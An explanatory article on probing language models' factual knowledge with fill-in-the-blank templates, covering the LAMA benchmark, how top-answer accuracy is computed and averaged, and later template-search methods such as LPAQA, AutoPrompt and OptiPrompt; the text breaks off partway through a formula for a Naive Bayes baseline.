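# Testing what language models know with fill-in-the-blank templates, and using the same test on edited models

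## What does it mean to ask a language model for a fact?

Factual knowledge probing tests which facts a language model can supply. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. A researcher writes a fact as a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks which word the model rates as most probable. If that word is "Florence", the answer counts as correct.

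Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London gave the method this form in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wanted to know how far a model trained only on running text could replace a database of facts. Researchers who alter single facts inside a trained model later adopted the same test to check their edits.

### Tokens and probabilities

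Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. "Florence" is a single token, but a rarer name is split into several.

For a given place in a text, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. It first turns the surrounding text into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a learned table with one row per token. A function known as the softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities. If $s_v$ is the score of token $v$, then

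$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token therefore gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one. Nothing in the formula stands for "no answer".

Language models differ in which context they use to predict a token. A left-to-right model, such as one in the GPT family, predicts each token from the tokens before it. If each word is one token, the probability the model gives the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" is the probability of "Dante", multiplied by the probability of "was" after "Dante", and so on up to the probability of "Florence" after "Dante was born in". To ask such a model for the birthplace, a tester gives it "Dante was born in" and reads the probabilities it assigns to the next token.

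BERT is a masked language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that during training, the developers hide a word in the middle of a text and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. To test BERT, the tester puts a special mask token in the gap and reads the probabilities at that position. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", BERT's estimate therefore depends on the year as well as the name.

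Seeing the words after the gap can change the answer. After "Dante was born in", "1265" is as true and grammatical a continuation as "Florence". If the year comes after the gap, a place is the obvious answer, but only a masked model can use that clue. Short sentences leave masked models with the same ambiguity. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", Petroni and colleagues report that the five most probable tokens from BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT versions they tested, were Manila, Philippines, February, December and Argentina. The recorded answer was Philippines.

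### A database entry and a prompt

The fact about Dante can also be recorded without a sentence, as the triple (Dante, born in, Florence), which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types and a set of triples that link one entity to another. The best-known public collection of such triples is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. In October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries.

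Wikidata gives each thing and each relation its own number ("place of birth" is P19), so things that share a name have different numbers. For example, there are two items called "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album. A fill-in-the-blank sentence contains only the name, not the number.

Someone who queries a database for (Dante, born in, X) gets the stored object or nothing. The query also has to use the database's own terms. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, a database stores a relation as "works-for", and a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets no correct answers. Safavi and Koutra write that a fixed scheme of permitted entities and relations allows complicated queries with accurate and consistent answers, but people have to design and maintain the scheme, and the resulting database is often very incomplete.

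Filling a database from text is laborious because it takes a chain of programs to find the names, work out which mentions refer to the same thing and extract the relations. A mistake early in the chain spreads to the later steps. A language model is appealing because it needs no schema or labelled examples and accepts any question a user can phrase.

To test a language model on a triple, the tester writes a template for the relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", and uses it for every person in the collection. The tester then fills in the subject and leaves the object blank to make a cloze prompt, such as "Dante was born in ___".

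A database query returns nothing if the database has no matching entry, but a prompt to a language model always yields a most probable token, however low its probability. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large's most probable completion of "Hamburg Airport is named after ___" was the surname "Hess", with a log-probability of −7.0, or about 0.09 per cent if the logarithm is natural. The recorded answer, "Hamburg", came fourth at −7.5.

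The basic test has no minimum probability for an answer, but a tester can add one and discard any answer that falls below it. Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023) did so in a study that Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) review in *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of this field.

### Two older tests

The blank in these templates comes from research on reading. In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed a new way to measure how readable a text is. He coined the word "cloze" for it, from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for how people mentally complete an unfinished shape. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*. An examiner takes a passage of around 300 words, deletes words at a regular interval, often every fifth or seventh, and asks readers to restore them. Only the original word counts as correct. A text is considered more readable if readers restore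 more of its missing words.

Taylor deleted words mechanically so that the blanks would sample all kinds of words. He contrasted this with the sentence-completion test, in which the examiner chooses the blanks in advance to find out whether a person knows particular points of information (quoted in Matuschak's notes on *Taylor, W. L. (1953). "Cloze Procedure"*). By that distinction, "Dante was born in ___" is a sentence-completion item, even though it is now called "cloze". The purpose is also different, since Taylor used readers' answers to grade the text, while Petroni and colleagues grade the model that fills in the blanks.

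Špetla and Foltýnek report that researchers have disputed what a correctly filled blank measures throughout the history of fill-in-the-blank tests. Filling some blanks requires understanding the whole passage, but a reader can fill others from the neighbouring words alone. In 1971 the psychologist John Carroll said that people can fill blanks correctly even in meaningless material, as long as the grammatical cues remain. This worry is stronger for BERT, because it was trained largely by filling blanks.

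The scoring comes instead from work on filling gaps in knowledge bases. Because these gaps are so common, researchers had for years been building models that learn from the existing triples and predict the missing ones. In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, represented each entity as a point in space and each relation as a movement, so that making the "born in" movement from Dante should lead to a point near Florence. To test the model, they took a true triple that they had kept out of the training data and removed one of its two entities. They then tried every entity in the collection in the empty place, ranked them by how well they fitted, and recorded the rank of the right one. They reported the average rank and the share of cases in which the right entity was in the top ten.

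Sometimes several answers are right. Many people were born in Florence, so when the expected answer is Dante, a model should not score lower for ranking another person born there above him. Bordes and colleagues therefore also computed a "filtered" score, removing the other known true answers from the list before ranking. On a test collection of 14,951 entities from the database Freebase, filtering raised the same model's top-ten share from 34.9 to 47.1 per cent.

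Petroni and colleagues kept the ranking and the filter, but they ranked a list of tokens instead of a list of entities, and they replaced the model trained on triples with an ordinary language model, used as its developers had released it. This changed what a good rank meant. Bordes and colleagues had withheld the test triples, so a high rank showed that the model could infer a fact absent from its training data. BERT's training data included English Wikipedia, which explicitly states many of the facts in the new test, so a high rank on that test looks more like memory than inference.

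### Knowing as answering

Under Petroni and colleagues' working definition, a language model knows a fact (subject, relation, object) if it correctly predicts the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They called their collection of facts and prompts LAMA, for "LAnguage Model Analysis". Later test builders kept the same premise, which *KAMEL*, a 2022 paper with a newer collection, states explicitly. If a model's top word for a language that Barack Obama speaks is "English", the tester assumes that the model knows the fact.

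This defines knowledge by behaviour. The model can arrive at "Florence" in any way, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to an entry for Dante, and it doesn't have to give the same answer when the question is worded differently. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT's good results need not have come about for the right reasons, since the model could have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences.

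The definition also treats knowledge as all or nothing, although it comes in degrees. The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. For his birthplace, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log-probability to one decimal place, −1.8, or about 17 per cent each, with Rome listed first. By the definition, BERT-large does not know where Conti was born, but a tiny change in the scores would have reversed that result. In the airport example, "Hamburg" would have earned full credit even with a probability of 0.1 per cent, as long as it ranked first.

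Not all researchers accept that a correct answer of this kind amounts to knowledge. Safavi and Koutra, who tend to put "knowledge" in quotation marks, found broad disagreement in 2021 over what models acquire from plain text. They attributed part of it to researchers setting different standards for what a model should know. In this literature, it is safest to read "knows" as meaning that the model answered the test correctly. Further experiments are needed to determine whether that amounts to knowledge.

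The word "probe" has two meanings. Petroni and colleagues use it for a set of prompts, and their evidence is the model's own output. Elsewhere in research on language models, a probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Youssef and colleagues describe a 2021 example in which Liétard and colleagues fed place names to language models and tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the resulting activations if two countries share a border.

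A cloze prompt and a classifier trained on the model's activations can give different results. The classifier may recover a fact that the model never ranks first when prompted. But because the classifier needs its own training examples, it is unclear how much of its success comes from the language model and how much from that training. A cloze prompt needs no extra training, but it can only reveal information that affects the model's output.

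Both the prompt and the behavioural definition also apply to knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's answer about a chosen fact while leaving its other answers alone. Some facts go out of date, for instance when a country elects a new president after the developers have collected their training text. Other statements in that text were always false, or concern private matters, such as a person's home address, that a model should not give out to anyone who asks. Retraining a large model from scratch to correct a handful of answers would be very expensive, so editing methods try to alter only what bears on the chosen fact. The new object that the model should give is called the edit target. If an editor wanted a model to name Ravenna as Dante's birthplace, the simplest check would be to run "Dante was born in ___" again and see whether "Ravenna" had replaced "Florence". By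 2023, Youssef and colleagues were able to list seven papers on updating what models know.

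## How is the top-answer score computed?

LAMA marks the model's top answer to each cloze prompt as right or wrong, then combines tens of thousands of these results into one percentage, the top-answer accuracy, which papers usually write as P@1. The percentage depends on easily overlooked choices, such as which words the model may answer with and whether every fact or every relation gets equal weight. Researchers have made these choices differently, so two scores "on LAMA" are not always comparable.

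### Four sources of facts

Petroni and colleagues took LAMA's 51,329 facts from four existing collections. They wanted to compare language models with programs that extract facts from text, and for three of the four collections they could identify Wikipedia text that states the facts.

Google-RE contains about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. LAMA uses three of its five relations, a total of 5,527 facts: place of birth (2,937), date of birth (1,825) and place of death (765). It leaves out the other two because most of their objects are several tokens long, which the test cannot handle.

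Three relations are too few for general conclusions, so Petroni and colleagues added T-REx, a collection of Wikidata facts that software had matched to Wikipedia sentences. They used 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in total. T-REx's creators found that 97.8 per cent of the matches in a test sample were correct, but *KAMEL* rates the quality as rather low because the tool that recognised the entities made mistakes. Most later studies use only the T-REx part of LAMA, and a "LAMA score" without further explanation usually means a score on that part.

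The third source, ConceptNet, supplies 11,458 everyday facts, such as that ravens can fly, in 16 relations. The last 305 facts come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Petroni and colleagues picked questions that make sense without the passage and rewrote them by hand as statements. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

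### Templates, tokens and vocabulary

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation for Google-RE and T-REx, and some of the resulting sentences are awkward. For example, one T-REx record in the copy of LAMA on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face has the subject "president of the French Republic", the relation "applies to jurisdiction" and the object "France". The template is "[X] is a legal term in [Y]", so the model has to complete "president of the French Republic is a legal term in ___".

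For ConceptNet, Petroni and colleagues took sentences from Open Mind Common Sense instead of using one template per relation. ConceptNet grew out of this collection of plain sentences about everyday things. For each triple, they looked for a sentence containing both the subject and the object, and blanked out the object. If they found several, they picked one at random.

They knew that a different wording would sometimes get better or worse answers from a given model, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what the models know.

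The blank always replaces the object. A tester can still ask for a subject by using the reverse relation, as T-REx does with "capital" and "capital of". Petroni and colleagues did not ask models to name the relation itself. A relation usually takes several words to express, and they saw no clear way to mark the answers when so many wordings would be acceptable.

Every object is a single token. If longer answers were allowed, a tester would have to decide how many partial answers to keep during generation, how to compare short answers with long ones, and whether to penalise repetition. Petroni and colleagues argued that these extra settings would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure. Generating several tokens with reliable probabilities was also an open research problem in 2019, especially for models like BERT. However, the restriction makes the test easier. *KAMEL* points out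 that words that are single tokens for many different models are very common, so the answers to geographical questions are often countries or large, well-known cities rather than small towns and villages.

Petroni and colleagues tested six models with vocabularies of very different sizes. ELMo, an earlier model that reads text in both directions, chooses from about 800,000 tokens, while BERT chooses from 30,000. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong answers that can outrank the right one. To make the comparison fair, they had every model rank only the tokens that all six vocabularies share, about 21,000. This shared list is case-sensitive.

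Even a small difference in this list may change a published score. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, retested a set of automatically generated prompts and got 42.2 per cent, where the original paper had reported 42.9 per cent. They suspected that the original paper had used a different vocabulary.

The effect can be much larger in recent models, which choose from far more possible answers. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, put 19,137 questions to a range of models. Many of the questions have several right answers, so they used the F1 score. For a single question, this is

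$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right answers given}}{\text{answers given} + \text{answers on record}}$$

which is 1 only if the model gives every recorded answer and nothing else. Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, scored 32.3 per cent when it could write anything. When the researchers limited it to a list of 3.6 million entity names, it scored 35.8 per cent. When they limited it further, to names that the database uses as objects of the relation in question, it scored 46.0 per cent. The model itself was the same each time. Part of the gain comes from spelling, because a model that has to pick a name from the list can't lose a mark for writing "PSG" instead of "Paris Saint-Germain".

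### Ranking the candidates

To score one prompt, the tester ranks the tokens in the shared vocabulary by probability and finds the position of the recorded object. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$,

$$\text{P@}k(s, r, o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{rank}(o) \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The P stands for precision, although the name is slightly misleading. In research on search engines, precision at ten is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, so one right answer among ten would score 0.1, whereas in LAMA it scores 1. LAMA's measure is the "top ten" share that Bordes and colleagues used to test how well models fill gaps in databases, with $k$ in place of ten. The search-engine definition and LAMA's agree when $k = 1$.

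Before ranking the answers, the tester applies a filter that Petroni and colleagues took from the same work. For example, if the collection includes both English and Indonesian as languages Barack Obama speaks, the tester removes English from the list when testing Indonesian.

The table shows BERT-large's five most probable tokens for Conti's birthplace and for a second prompt from the 2019 paper. The log-probabilities are again assumed to be natural logarithms.

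| Rank | "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___" | "Birds have ___" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome (17%) | wings (17%) |
| 2 | **Florence** (17%) | nests (5%) |
| 3 | Naples (15%) | **feathers** (4%) |
| 4 | Milan (9%) | died (2%) |
| 5 | Bologna (8%) | eggs (2%) |

The recorded answers are in bold. For Conti, P@1 is 0 and P@2 is 1. The filter makes no difference because he had only one birthplace. BERT-large gave about 65 per cent of its probability to five Italian cities, but its P@1 on this prompt is the same as if it had answered "Tokyo".

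P@1 is also 0 for the bird prompt, even though the model's first answer, "wings", is true. It counts as wrong because the recorded answer is "feathers". The filter would remove "wings" only if the collection also contained the fact that birds have wings.

Other answers are marked wrong because their form differs from that of the recorded object. For "Pope Clement VII has the position of ___", the recorded object is "pope", and BERT-large ranked "cardinal" first, "Pope" second and "pope" third. Even if "Pope" had come first, it would have been marked wrong because of its capital letter. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large gave "dogs" a probability of about 74 per cent, but the recorded object is "dog".

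### From single facts to one percentage

To get a score for a whole collection, the tester first averages over the facts in each relation and then over the relations. If $R$ is the set of relations and $D_r$ is the set of subject–object pairs for relation $r$, then

$$\text{P@}k = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \text{P@}k(s, r, o)$$

On Google-RE, BERT-large scored 16.1 per cent on places of birth, 1.4 per cent on dates of birth and 14.0 per cent on places of death. The published total of 10.5 per cent is the plain average of these three scores. Counting all 5,527 facts equally would have raised it to about 11.0 per cent, because place of birth is the largest relation and has the highest score.

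Weighting each relation equally keeps one large, easy relation from dominating the score. El Hamdani and colleagues average the same way for this reason, and give languages spoken as an example of a relation that could inflate a pooled score. The disadvantage is that each fact in a small relation counts for more. The two capital-city relations in T-REx contain 2.8 per cent of the facts but get 4.9 per cent of the weight. Leaving them out would lower BERT-large's T-REx score from 32.3 to about 30.1 per cent, because it did so well on them.

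A competition held in 2026 instead averages scores over all test questions, regardless of relation. It asks models with up to 32 billion parameters to list all the objects for a subject and a relation, without looking anything up. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry that scored 0.684 out of 1 on the 475 test questions. Only ten of those questions ask for all the winners of an award, one of the two hardest relations for this entry. Giving the six relations equal weight would have lowered the score to about 0.646.

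### The 2019 results

The next table gives the main P@1 results from 2019, in per cent. BERT-base is the smaller of the two BERT versions.

| Source | Majority baseline | Relation extraction, with oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| – one-to-one (2 relations) | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
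| – many-to-one (23) | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| – many-to-many (16) | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The majority baseline ignores the subject and always gives the most common object of the relation. Of the six models in the study, only the two versions of BERT beat this baseline on T-REx. Transformer-XL, a left-to-right model, scored 18.3 per cent, and the other three scored below 10 per cent.

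The paper could describe BERT as competitive with older ways of building a database because of the relation extraction column. Petroni and colleagues gave the Wikipedia sentences matched to the test facts to an existing program that finds triples in sentences, then looked up each subject among the triples it found. When they linked names to entities by exact spelling, the program scored only 6.1 per cent on T-REx. In a more generous version, an "oracle" did the linking. If the program had found any triple with the right relation in the sentence, the oracle corrected its subject and object, even if both were wrong. This raised the score to 33.8 per cent.

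BERT-large came within 1.5 points of the extraction program's 33.8 per cent without access to the sentences, which was surprising for a model that nobody had trained to answer such questions. But the comparison is with only one program, from 2017, and its score depended heavily on the linking, ranging from 6.1 to 33.8 per cent. To test whether BERT had an advantage because it had processed more text, Petroni and colleagues gave the extraction program an additional collection of Wikipedia articles, but its score hardly changed.

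BERT-large did best on one-to-one relations, in which each subject has one object and each object has one subject. T-REx has only two of these, "capital" and "capital of", so the score of 74.5 per cent covers only facts about capitals. In many-to-one relations, such as place of birth, many subjects share an object. In many-to-many relations, such as shared borders, a subject can also have several objects. BERT-large scored 24.3 per cent on many-to-many relations, barely two points above the majority baseline. It may have got different facts right from the baseline, so the close scores don't show that it merely repeated the most common object.

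On dates of birth, BERT-large's 1.4 per cent was below the baseline of 1.9 per cent. On SQuAD, DrQA, a question-answering system that first searches Wikipedia for relevant articles, scored 37.5 per cent, more than twice BERT-large's score. The gap was much smaller when Petroni and colleagues counted a right answer anywhere in the top ten.

### Counting by fact or by object

The majority baseline reaches 22.0 per cent on T-REx because a few objects dominate many of the relations. Zhong and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the native-language facts have the object "French", and 72 per cent of the continent facts have "Antarctica". In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) calculated that a relation's five most common objects cover 48 per cent of its facts on average. They also built a comparison set with the same 41 relations, in which each object of a relation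 occurs equally often. In that set, the most common object covers only 1.7 per cent.

Petroni and colleagues also gave the 2019 baseline some information about the answers by counting objects in the test data itself. Zhong and colleagues instead found the most common objects in a separate set of Wikidata facts, and always answering with those objects scored 17.3 per cent on T-REx. El Hamdani and colleagues also count objects outside the test set. The majority baseline has an F1 score of only 5.1 per cent on their questions, which makes their results easier to interpret than a T-REx score.

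Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, kept the T-REx facts and changed the averaging. They first computed the accuracy separately for each object in a relation, and then averaged over the objects. If $O_r$ is the set of different objects in relation $r$, the score for the relation is

$$\frac{1}{|O_r|} \sum_{o \in O_r} \frac{\text{facts with object } o \text{ that the model gets right}}{\text{facts with object } o}$$

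As before, the final figure is the average over all relations.

A relation might contain ten facts about people's native languages. The object is "French" for six people, and Italian, Dutch, Swedish and Polish for the other four. One model always predicts "French". Another predicts the right language for those four people but for only one of the six French speakers.

| | By fact | By object |
|---|---|---|
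| Always answers "French" | 6/10 = 60% | (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 20% |
| Right on four rare languages and one French speaker | 5/10 = 50% | (1/6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 83% |

The first model scores higher when each fact counts equally, but much lower when each object does. A method that always gives the same answer for a relation, such as the majority baseline, can get only one object right, so its score by object is one divided by the number of different objects. The relations in T-REx have 151 different objects on average, though some have far fewer. Across all 41 relations, the majority baseline scores 22.0 per cent by fact and 2.2 per cent by object.

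BERT-large's score with the original templates drops only from 32.3 to 25.7 per cent. Its lead over the baseline therefore grows from about 10 points to more than 23, which is good evidence that BERT-large does more than repeat the most common answer for each relation. It could still be guessing from subtler cues, such as the sound of a person's name, and counting by object might not reveal this.

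Counting by object gives a lot of weight to objects with few facts. In the example, the one Polish speaker counts as much as all six French speakers together, so getting that one answer right or wrong by chance changes the score by 20 points. The average by fact is steadier, but it is hard to interpret without the majority baseline for comparison.

Papers name these averages differently. Jiang and colleagues call the average by fact "micro" and the average by object "macro", although both are then averaged over relations. El Hamdani and colleagues use "macro" for the average over relations itself. Readers therefore need the formula to tell which average a "macro-averaged" score uses.

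### Several true answers, one on record

The filter can only remove true answers that are in the data. In the 2019 paper's example, the recorded answer for "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___" is Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India first and Uganda second. Kenya also has diplomatic relations with India, so the model passes only if the data includes that fact.

It is also unclear how consistently researchers have applied the filter. The formulas in Jiang and colleagues and in Zhong and colleagues compare the model's top token with the one recorded object. Jiang and colleagues note in a footnote that a person may speak several languages but that they accept only one. *KAMEL* also describes LAMA as accepting only the recorded object, so if Obama's recorded language is English, a model that answers "Indonesian" is wrong. Yet Jiang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both report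 31.1 per cent for BERT-base with the original templates, the same as the 2019 figure, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much difference the filter makes.

*KAMEL* counts 31,479 different combinations of subject and relation in T-REx, of which 1,035 (about 3 per cent) have more than one recorded object. Wikidata is incomplete, so the number with more than one true object must be higher.

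Scoring only the top answer can also make a model look better than it is. In *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) took seven LAMA relations that often have several objects and collected full lists of objects from Wikidata for about 200 subjects per relation. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation and measured whether BERT-large's top answer was right. They also measured the best F1 score it could reach if the tester cut off its ranked list at the ideal point, which requires knowing the answers.

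With the best prompt for each measure, the top answer was right for 93.4 per cent of countries' official languages, while the F1 score for the full list was 83.6 per cent. For the languages a person speaks, the figures were 92.5 and 72.8 per cent, and for occupations 59.0 and 33.2 per cent. So a model can name one language that a person speaks and still do poorly on the full list. A tester who doesn't know the answers has to choose the cut-off by a rule, and the best rule that Singhania and colleagues tried lowered the average F1 score over the seven relations from 61.3 to 49.5 per cent. About 28 per cent of the right objects never appeared among BERT-large's candidates.

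Fill-in-the-blank sentences are still used. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defends them as a controlled test because scores on ordinary questions also depend on the model's fluency and style. But El Hamdani and colleagues and the 2026 competition both mark complete sets of answers instead of one recorded object. The competition's scoring program also accepts alternative names and counts a number as right if it is within 5 per cent of the recorded value.

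Unlike LAMA, the competition also includes questions that have no answer. For nearly a fifth of its questions, such as the city in which Barack Obama died, the right answer is an empty set. A model that returns nothing gets full marks for that question, and a model that names any city gets zero. Khalil and Mourad report that the organisers' baseline system, which scored 0.296 overall, never leaves an answer empty and so fails all of these questions.

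## Do better-worded templates uncover more knowledge?

Petroni and colleagues regarded their 2019 scores as a lower bound on the models' knowledge, since the models might get more answers right with other templates. Over the next two years, other researchers searched for better wordings and raised BERT-base's top-answer accuracy on T-REx from 31.1 to 48.6 per cent. Part of this increase came from the search, which had fitted the new prompts to the answers that are common.

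### The lower-bound argument

Jiang and colleagues pointed out that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded differently from the template. A model trained on "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" might still fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in ___". That failure would show only that this wording did not work.

To put the argument exactly, let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows, and $C(t)$ the set it gets right with template $t$. If a model can only get a fact right by knowing it, every $C(t)$ lies inside $K$, so

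$$|K| \;\ge\; |C(t_1) \cup C(t_2) \cup \dots| \;\ge\; \max_t |C(t)|$$

Adding templates can then only bring the estimate closer to the true number. But the inequality fails if some right answers don't come from the model's knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of DirectX, a Microsoft product. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first with about 35 per cent and Microsoft second with 11 per cent. For "DirectX is created by ___", Microsoft came first, still with about 11 per cent, because Intel had fallen to 10 per cent. These percentages assume that the published logarithms are natural.

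### Mining and paraphrasing

Jiang and colleagues called their collection of new templates LPAQA, for "LM Prompt And Query Archive". They mined some of the templates from Wikipedia. For each relation, they took known subject-object pairs, looked for sentences that mention both, and kept the words in between. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives the template "[X] was born in [Y]".

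This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", where only "is" stands between the two names. So the researchers also used a program that analyses grammar to find the chain of words linking the subject to the object, which gives "capital of [X] is [Y]". Mining also turns up useless patterns such as "[X], [Y]". The researchers kept the 40 most frequent templates per relation, excluding any longer than ten words or made up only of function words and punctuation.

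The researchers made other templates by back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. A translation program turned each starting template into seven German versions, and each of these into seven English ones. The researchers ranked the 49 results by the combined probability of the two translations and kept the most probable. "[X] shares a border with [Y]" might become "[X] adjoins [Y]".

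To choose between the candidates, they collected about 950 more Wikidata facts per relation, none of which were in the test set, and measured how many of these each template got right. They also combined templates into a weighted ensemble, in which the score of object $o$ for subject $s$ is

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_i w_i \log P(o \mid s, t_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to one. Training sets them separately for each relation to make the correct objects in the training facts as probable as possible. Because the formula averages logarithms, an object scores badly if even one template with a substantial weight gives it a very low probability.

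BERT-base scored 34.1 per cent on T-REx with the best single template for each relation and 39.6 per cent with the weighted ensemble. BERT-large's score rose from 32.3 per cent to 39.4 per cent with the best single templates and to 43.9 per cent with the ensemble.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how many facts BERT-base got right with at least one of the templates. This "oracle" score ranged from 47.9 to 52.6 per cent, depending on how they generated the templates. It corresponds to the union in the inequality above, so by the lower-bound argument BERT-base knows about half of the facts in T-REx. However, a tester must already know the answer to pick the successful template for each fact, and with dozens of attempts per fact, some will succeed by luck.

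Tiny changes in a template's wording could have large effects on accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues changed "[X] plays in [Y] position" to "[X] plays at [Y] position", accuracy on athletes' playing positions rose by 23.2 points. Replacing "was created in" with "was made in" raised accuracy on countries of origin by 10.8 points.

A 2021 breakdown by Zhong and colleagues shows that the best single templates helped mainly where LAMA's own template was very poor. For country of citizenship, LAMA uses "[X] is [Y] citizen", which calls for an adjective, but the recorded answers are country names. BERT-base completed "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen" with "Danish", where the recorded answer is "Norway". It got none of the 966 citizenship facts right with this template, but 41.5 per cent with "[X] is a citizen of [Y]".

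Accuracy also rose from 0.6 to 59.8 per cent on religion and from 0.5 to 23.7 per cent on playing positions. Averaged over all 41 relations, these three gains come to about 3 points, which is the whole improvement from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent. In the other 38 relations, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Searching with gradients

Jiang and colleagues also tried a more direct search, using gradients. Here, a gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's input numbers would change the probability of the right answer. They gave up on this method because it was unstable and often produced unnatural English. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) made it work by accepting prompts that no person would write.

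In AutoPrompt, a prompt consists of the subject, then five or seven "trigger tokens", then the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every subject in a relation. They all start out as mask tokens, and the program replaces them one at a time. For each replacement, it first makes a shortlist of $k$ tokens:

$$\text{shortlist} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\; \left[\, e_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) \,\right]$$

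Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which moving the current trigger token's embedding would make the right object $o$ more probable. The program shortlists the tokens whose embeddings lie furthest in that direction. Because the gradient gives only an estimate, the program then runs the model with each shortlisted token and keeps the one that works best on a separate batch of training facts.

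Shin and colleagues trained the prompts on up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in the test set. They didn't allow trigger tokens to be proper nouns or correct answers from the training facts, so that the search couldn't put a common answer in the prompt. The resulting prompt for the kind of music Hall Overton plays is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___". The prompt for playing positions does contain the sports terms "striker", "baseman" and "defensive".

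OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, no longer uses real tokens at all. In BERT-base, every embedding consists of 768 numbers, and the vocabulary contains only about 30,000 of the possible combinations. OptiPrompt fills the places between the subject and the blank with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, which can be any lists of 768 numbers. If a relation has $N$ training facts, and fact number $i$ has subject $s_i$ and object $o_i$, OptiPrompt minimises the loss

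$$L(v_1, \dots, v_m) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(o_i \mid s_i, v_1, \dots, v_m)$$

The loss is small when the model gives the right objects high probabilities. Training changes only the vectors, not BERT's own parameters. With five vectors, training can adjust 3,840 numbers per relation, using 800 training facts and another 200 to choose the best version. OptiPrompt scored 47.6 per cent when the five vectors started at random values, and 48.6 per cent when they started as the embeddings of the words in LAMA's template.

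Qin and Eisner (2021) independently developed a similar method in *Learning How to Ask*. They use an example to explain why vectors might do better than words. The template "[X] performed until his death in [Y]" suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt, and adjusting the vectors for "performed" and "his" could make it less specific about occupation and sex. Their best combination of such prompts scored 50.7 per cent with BERT-base, and they reached 48.1 per cent even when all the vectors started at random.

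| Method | What the search chooses | T-REx, BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's manual templates | nothing | 31.1 |
| LPAQA, best single template | a template | 34.1 |
| LPAQA, weighted ensemble | the weights of many templates | 39.6 |
| AutoPrompt | five tokens | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | several vectors | 48.6 |

The AutoPrompt figure comes from Zhong and colleagues' retest. Shin and colleagues reported up to 43.3 per cent and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

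### What prompts learn from their training facts

All these methods fit prompts to training facts that don't appear in the test. Zhong and colleagues showed that for many relations, facts about some subjects help to predict facts about others. Researchers had assumed that fitting prompts this way was harmless, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

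They first tried to answer the test questions without any language model. To improve on the majority baseline's 17.3 per cent, they used a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that also takes the words of the subject's name into account. If the name consists of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the classifier picks the object with the highest value of

$$P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(o \mid w_i)$$

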